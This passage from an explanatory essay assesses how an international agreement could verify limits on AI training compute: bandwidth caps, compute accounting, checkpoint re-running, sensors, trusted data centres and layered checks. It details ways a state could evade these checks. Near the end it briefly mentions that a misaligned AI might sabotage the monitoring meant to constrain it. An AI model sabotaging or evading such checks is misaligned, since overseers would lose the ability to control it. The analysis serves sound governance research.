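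MIRI has had to correct its own forecasts. The simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) originally assumed 16-fold compression, but Rahman raised this to 150-fold after the Covenant result. It estimates what a cheater would spend on hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP, using groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents. The cost is $30.7 million if each group has a connection of 100 megabits per second, about $119 million at 30 megabits, and $2.79 billion at 10. The cap in the Llama example is 1 megabit per second. These figures are extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 groups, but they suggest that cost rises steeply as bandwidth falls.

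Rahman nevertheless advises against using bandwidth caps on hidden groups that use ordinary internet lines, because a government would have to slow down everyone's broadband to have an effect. This objection doesn't apply in a declared facility, where inspectors can restrict the cables to particular chips.

Two warnings from outside the team mainly concern training that nobody has found. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling up. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also expect detection to become harder, though they think export controls will remain useful. For chips in known buildings, the cap still had a wide margin in 2026. But Scher and colleagues were right to tie the gap between training and inference to "the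 algorithms of 2025".

### When training consists mostly of inference

The cap works only if training requires groups to exchange a lot of data, and some newer methods don't require this. A developer can have a model write large amounts of text, known as synthetic data, and train another model on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and is trained to favour the approaches that score well. Both methods can use a lot of inference for each adjustment to the weights. The groups mostly exchange text, which the cap has to let through.

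Scher and Thiergart partly foresaw this in 2024, when they warned that generating synthetic data might come to account for most of the computing used in training, and that interconnect limits wouldn't prevent it. How much this weakens the cap depends on the share of computing that goes into generating text, which neither they nor Barnett estimate.

The cap would still hinder reinforcement learning somewhat. The groups that attempt the problems need updated weights from time to time, and a full copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 75 days to arrive under the cap. They would have to work with an old version, wait for the switch to open or receive heavily compressed updates. Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to distribute than the initial training of a model, so the cap may not be much of an obstacle. Generating synthetic data avoids the problem if the model that writes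 the data stays the same.

Recorded workloads have the same problem. If the readings don't depend on what a model is writing about, they will look the same whether it is producing training data or answering customers. Chips built only for inference wouldn't help either. Scher and Thiergart hope that manufacturers could make such chips too inefficient for training, but even if they succeeded, the chips could still generate training data.

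A verifier would therefore have to look at the text itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a filter that one country designs and the other runs on all of its models' inputs and outputs. The filter reports only whether the content is permitted. They expect it to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of inference and to take one or two years to develop. It could miss many violations and still be useful, because serious cheating would probably take many queries and inspectors need to catch only one. But all the text has to pass through the filter, and someone has to examine the flagged text, which may be secret. Scher and Thiergart designed the filter to find prohibited subjects, such as cyberattacks. Training data would be harder to recognise because it can look like any other text.

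Inference can also make a model more capable without new training. Current "reasoning" models do better on hard problems when they run for longer. Barnett notes that governments may have to monitor inference if this makes models dangerous, though such inference might take so much computing that only large clusters, already under monitoring, could do it. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to contribute much to superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so governments would need to reconsider that judgement before relying on a cap that does not cover inference.

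## Combining the checks, and how outside researchers judge the result

Each check on a declared chip covers only some of its time or rules out only one kind of misuse, so inspectors have to combine the results. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this through compute accounting. A data centre's operator declares what all its chips did and for how long. Inspectors confirm as much of this as they can by reading code, classifying workloads or repeating parts of the computation. The operator then has to show that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for a prohibited training run.

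### How complete the accounts must be

The following estimate is an illustration, not the team's own calculation. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s reach the Strict Threshold in about 1.17 days. In a 30-day month, the unconfirmed time must stay below that:

*1.17 days ÷ 30 days ≈ 3.9 per cent.*

Inspectors would therefore have to confirm about 96 per cent of the site's capacity. The rest is equivalent to 390 chips running all month.

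Inspectors couldn't reset the allowance each month, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it later. A cheater who stayed just within the monthly allowance could perform nearly 12 × 10^24 operations in a year. Over a full year, only 0.32 per cent of the time on 10,000 chips could go unconfirmed. A state could also combine unconfirmed time from several sites through distributed training, so the allowance has to apply to the whole country.

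Even complete accounts can hide a large run, because chips often do more arithmetic than a job needs. During training they may discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A cheater could claim that the extra 5 × 10^24 operations were this kind of repetition but use them for something else, even though they amount to five times the Strict Threshold. The 2025 draft would ban the declared run anyway, but two permitted runs just below the threshold could together hide enough operations for a third.

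*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sensors outside the chips to detect the extra work. Inspectors would check whether the declared job ran more slowly than necessary, whether the chips drew more power than it required, and whether the detailed readings fit the job. Inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast an efficient operator would have finished, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Baker and colleagues also expect sensors to be imprecise, and recommend them mainly where a small undeclared fraction would do little harm. Under the Strict Threshold, even a small undeclared fraction matters, so at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors relying on sensors alone would have to measure a year's work to within about a third of one per cent.

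### Re-running declared work

Re-running the training is a more direct test. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and records the data and settings used between them. Inspectors pick a stretch at random, repeat the training from its first checkpoint, and check whether they get the next one. They need far fewer chips than the operator did because they repeat only a sample.

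If a share *f* of the declared stretches is false, the chance that *n* random re-runs all miss the false ones is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the allowances in the illustration above, assuming that all stretches are the same size and that re-running a false one always exposes it.

| H100s at the site | Period | Largest share that can go unconfirmed | Re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a false share of that size |
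|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 days | 39% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 3.9% | 76 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 0.32% | About 930 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 0.032% | About 9,350 |

The numbers look manageable, but the second assumption is optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fabricate records that pass a re-run, which inspectors would need further tests to catch. A re-run also confirms only that the declared work leads to the declared result. The chips could also have done something else, so inspectors would still need sensors or another check to deal with the repeated operations.

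Deciding where to do the re-running is harder. The records include the model's weights, code and data, which no operator would send to a rival's laboratory. Inspectors can't rely on the operator's computers, which might falsely report a match. The two sides therefore need a data centre they both trust, where neither can steal the records or falsify the result. It would report only whether the records match. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They rate the feasibility of re-running as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop.

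Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the building. The inspecting state would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner room. The inspected state would control the space around it, block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information leaves. Someone could still bribe a guard, but operators already run that risk in their own data centres.

Chips made by the inspected state would cause a further problem, since inspectors might need the same kind of chip to reproduce the state's work and couldn't rule out a backdoor in the chip. The operator could instead convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. Software could also imitate the foreign chip, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself.

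### The case for several layers

The 2025 draft applies Scher and Thiergart's point that weaker measures can be useful "when stacked together". Article VII lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations and re-running. The agreement's technical body would choose among them and could also limit the chips' speed, numerical precision or connections. The United States and China would also check each other using their own intelligence services, so a mistake by the joint inspectors wouldn't leave either country without evidence.

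Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, in return for more automated checks. Scher and colleagues propose this to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies. But a government planning a secret training run would have good reason to choose such a site, and the automated checks still need more development than the others.

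As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off chips if the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about them. Inspectors must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. This is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing, because inspectors can examine the site's power supply and backup generators. The fallback is a good option while the other methods are immature, but it is expensive. The technical body would be under pressure to approve a doubtful method if the alternative was to shut down services that millions of people use.

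The benefit of combining checks depends on how they fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three checks each miss 30 per cent of violations and that their failures are independent. The share that escapes all three is

*0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.*

If each check still misses 30 per cent of cases, but a single flaw defeats all three in 20 per cent, the combined system misses slightly more than 20 per cent. If the shared flaw explains every failure, three checks are no better than one. A capable state would look for such a flaw, and the mutually trusted data centre is an obvious place to start, because sensors, network monitors and re-running might all depend on it to analyse their data.

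Adding checks on declared chips also does not help find hidden ones. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will attack the part of the system least likely to catch it, so the whole is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 97 per cent of violations on declared chips but only half of hidden clusters. A cheater would then hide a cluster and have an even chance of success. If Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about finding hidden chips are justified, there is a limit to how much better checks inside declared facilities can help. However, Baker and colleagues note that a state might combine small violations of both kinds.

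### What outside researchers propose

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made an early attempt to pair each verification method with a way to evade it. They covered ten methods, from satellite images and customs records to chips that report misuse. A state could, for example, put a data centre underground and release its heat into a large body of water, or buy chips through shell companies. They recommended combining methods so that one would cover the gaps in another. They thought some methods were ready to use, while others might need several years of research. They left for later a more demanding exercise in which one team tries to defeat the whole system and another repairs it.

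Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and examined likely attacks in more detail. They propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle confirm that declared work is accurately described and permitted, that known chips do no undeclared work, and that every large cluster has been declared.

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Hard to protect, and insecure chips may need replacing |
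| Devices that copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned networking hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips, combined with re-running | Imprecise, and probably dependent on trusted data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

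They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system. But they expect that a state could probably get round the first three layers until researchers and engineers make substantial progress. The other three could start soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers.

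The outside researchers' conclusion also applies to larger violations than the ones MIRI's team wants to stop. They set out to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, but even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 10^25 operations at the draft's assumed speed, ten times the Strict Threshold. They also doubt that states can prevent training runs of a fixed size indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification mainly to gain time for building defences. MIRI's team wants a halt that could last decades, and relies on the draft's research restrictions to sustain it.

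In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this view while assuming that distributed training will work well and that armed forces will use AI for secret purposes.

In their scheme, equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it, so the operator can't substitute different data later. The operator then sends the data itself to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there check the data against the code and test whether the computation followed the rules.

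The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features, which already exist on some AI chips and let two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. They could also come from new devices on the network, which Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install after as little as several months of focused work. Using both would protect against a flaw in either, but both would rely on the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues still list a plan for building that data centre among the open research problems, along with whether confidential computing can resist extremely sophisticated attacks.

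Cankaya's design would avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter sends the same signal to two computers, one owned by each country. The splitter contains no electronics that could conceal tampering, and each country has to trust only its own computer. During normal operation, the inspecting state receives only short codes derived from the traffic. It can later pick some codes at random and require the operator to produce the original data in a sealed room inside the facility, where computers from both sides examine the data and release only an agreed result.

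Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, using existing components, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware. The system still needs to be built and tested. A software fault or a stray cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch between codes, so a cheater might blame a malfunction. The two sides would need an agreed way to investigate. The design does not cover hidden data centres, which Cankaya regards as mainly a political problem.

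These assessments are less independent than they may appear. Scher co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report, Barnett co-wrote both the 2024 survey of ten methods and MIRI's draft agreement, and Cankaya belongs to MIRI's team. None of Baker and colleagues belongs to that team, but one of them, Miles Brundage, also worked on Harack and colleagues' report.

### The sceptical case

Some evidence supports the pessimists whom the UN board described as thinking verification "totally impossible", and much of it comes from researchers who are hopeful about verification. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing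 and related security features. Cankaya adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

This evidence counts heavily against any plan that relies on today's AI chips to report on themselves, including the version of Harack and colleagues' scheme that uses confidential computing. It is weaker against simple, guarded external devices, because designers can put security ahead of speed and inspectors can replace a faulty unit. But Baker and colleagues caution that dedicated security devices also have a poor record.

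Nearly all of these checks require the suspected state to cooperate. Harack and colleagues accept that spying alone can't reliably reveal everything a rival computes, and that without political will most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. But even a state that formally agrees to cooperate could undermine whistleblower programmes and interviews by threatening the people they depend on. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, but these would offer limited protection to someone whose family remains within the government's reach.

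### When the attacker has advanced AI

Scher and Thiergart expect their checks to fail even against AI at the level of human experts. The strongest attackers they considered in 2024 were operations equivalent to about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They wrote that with expert-level AI, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AI workers. A superintelligent system might also break the cryptography behind signed reports, or find ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors monitor. Scher and Thiergart think designing checks against such a system now is probably futile.

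AI had moved some way in this direction by December 2026. AI agents work in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a state's ability to search for flaws now depends less on how many experts it employs. This is especially bad for security features inside AI chips, because engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture and the same flaw may exist in every chip of that model. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures.

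Defenders can use AI as well to look for flaws before installation or to prove that the design of a simple monitoring device does what it should. Such a proof wouldn't show that the factory had followed the design, so inspectors would still have to examine the finished devices. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might sabotage the checks it is supposed to protect.

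Scher and colleagues expect that the longer AI development continues before an agreement, the harder it will be to monitor permitted AI use, and that monitoring may become impossible. If AI exposed a serious flaw in the monitoring after an agreement had begun, the draft would require owners to switch off the affected chips until inspectors had another reliable way to check them.
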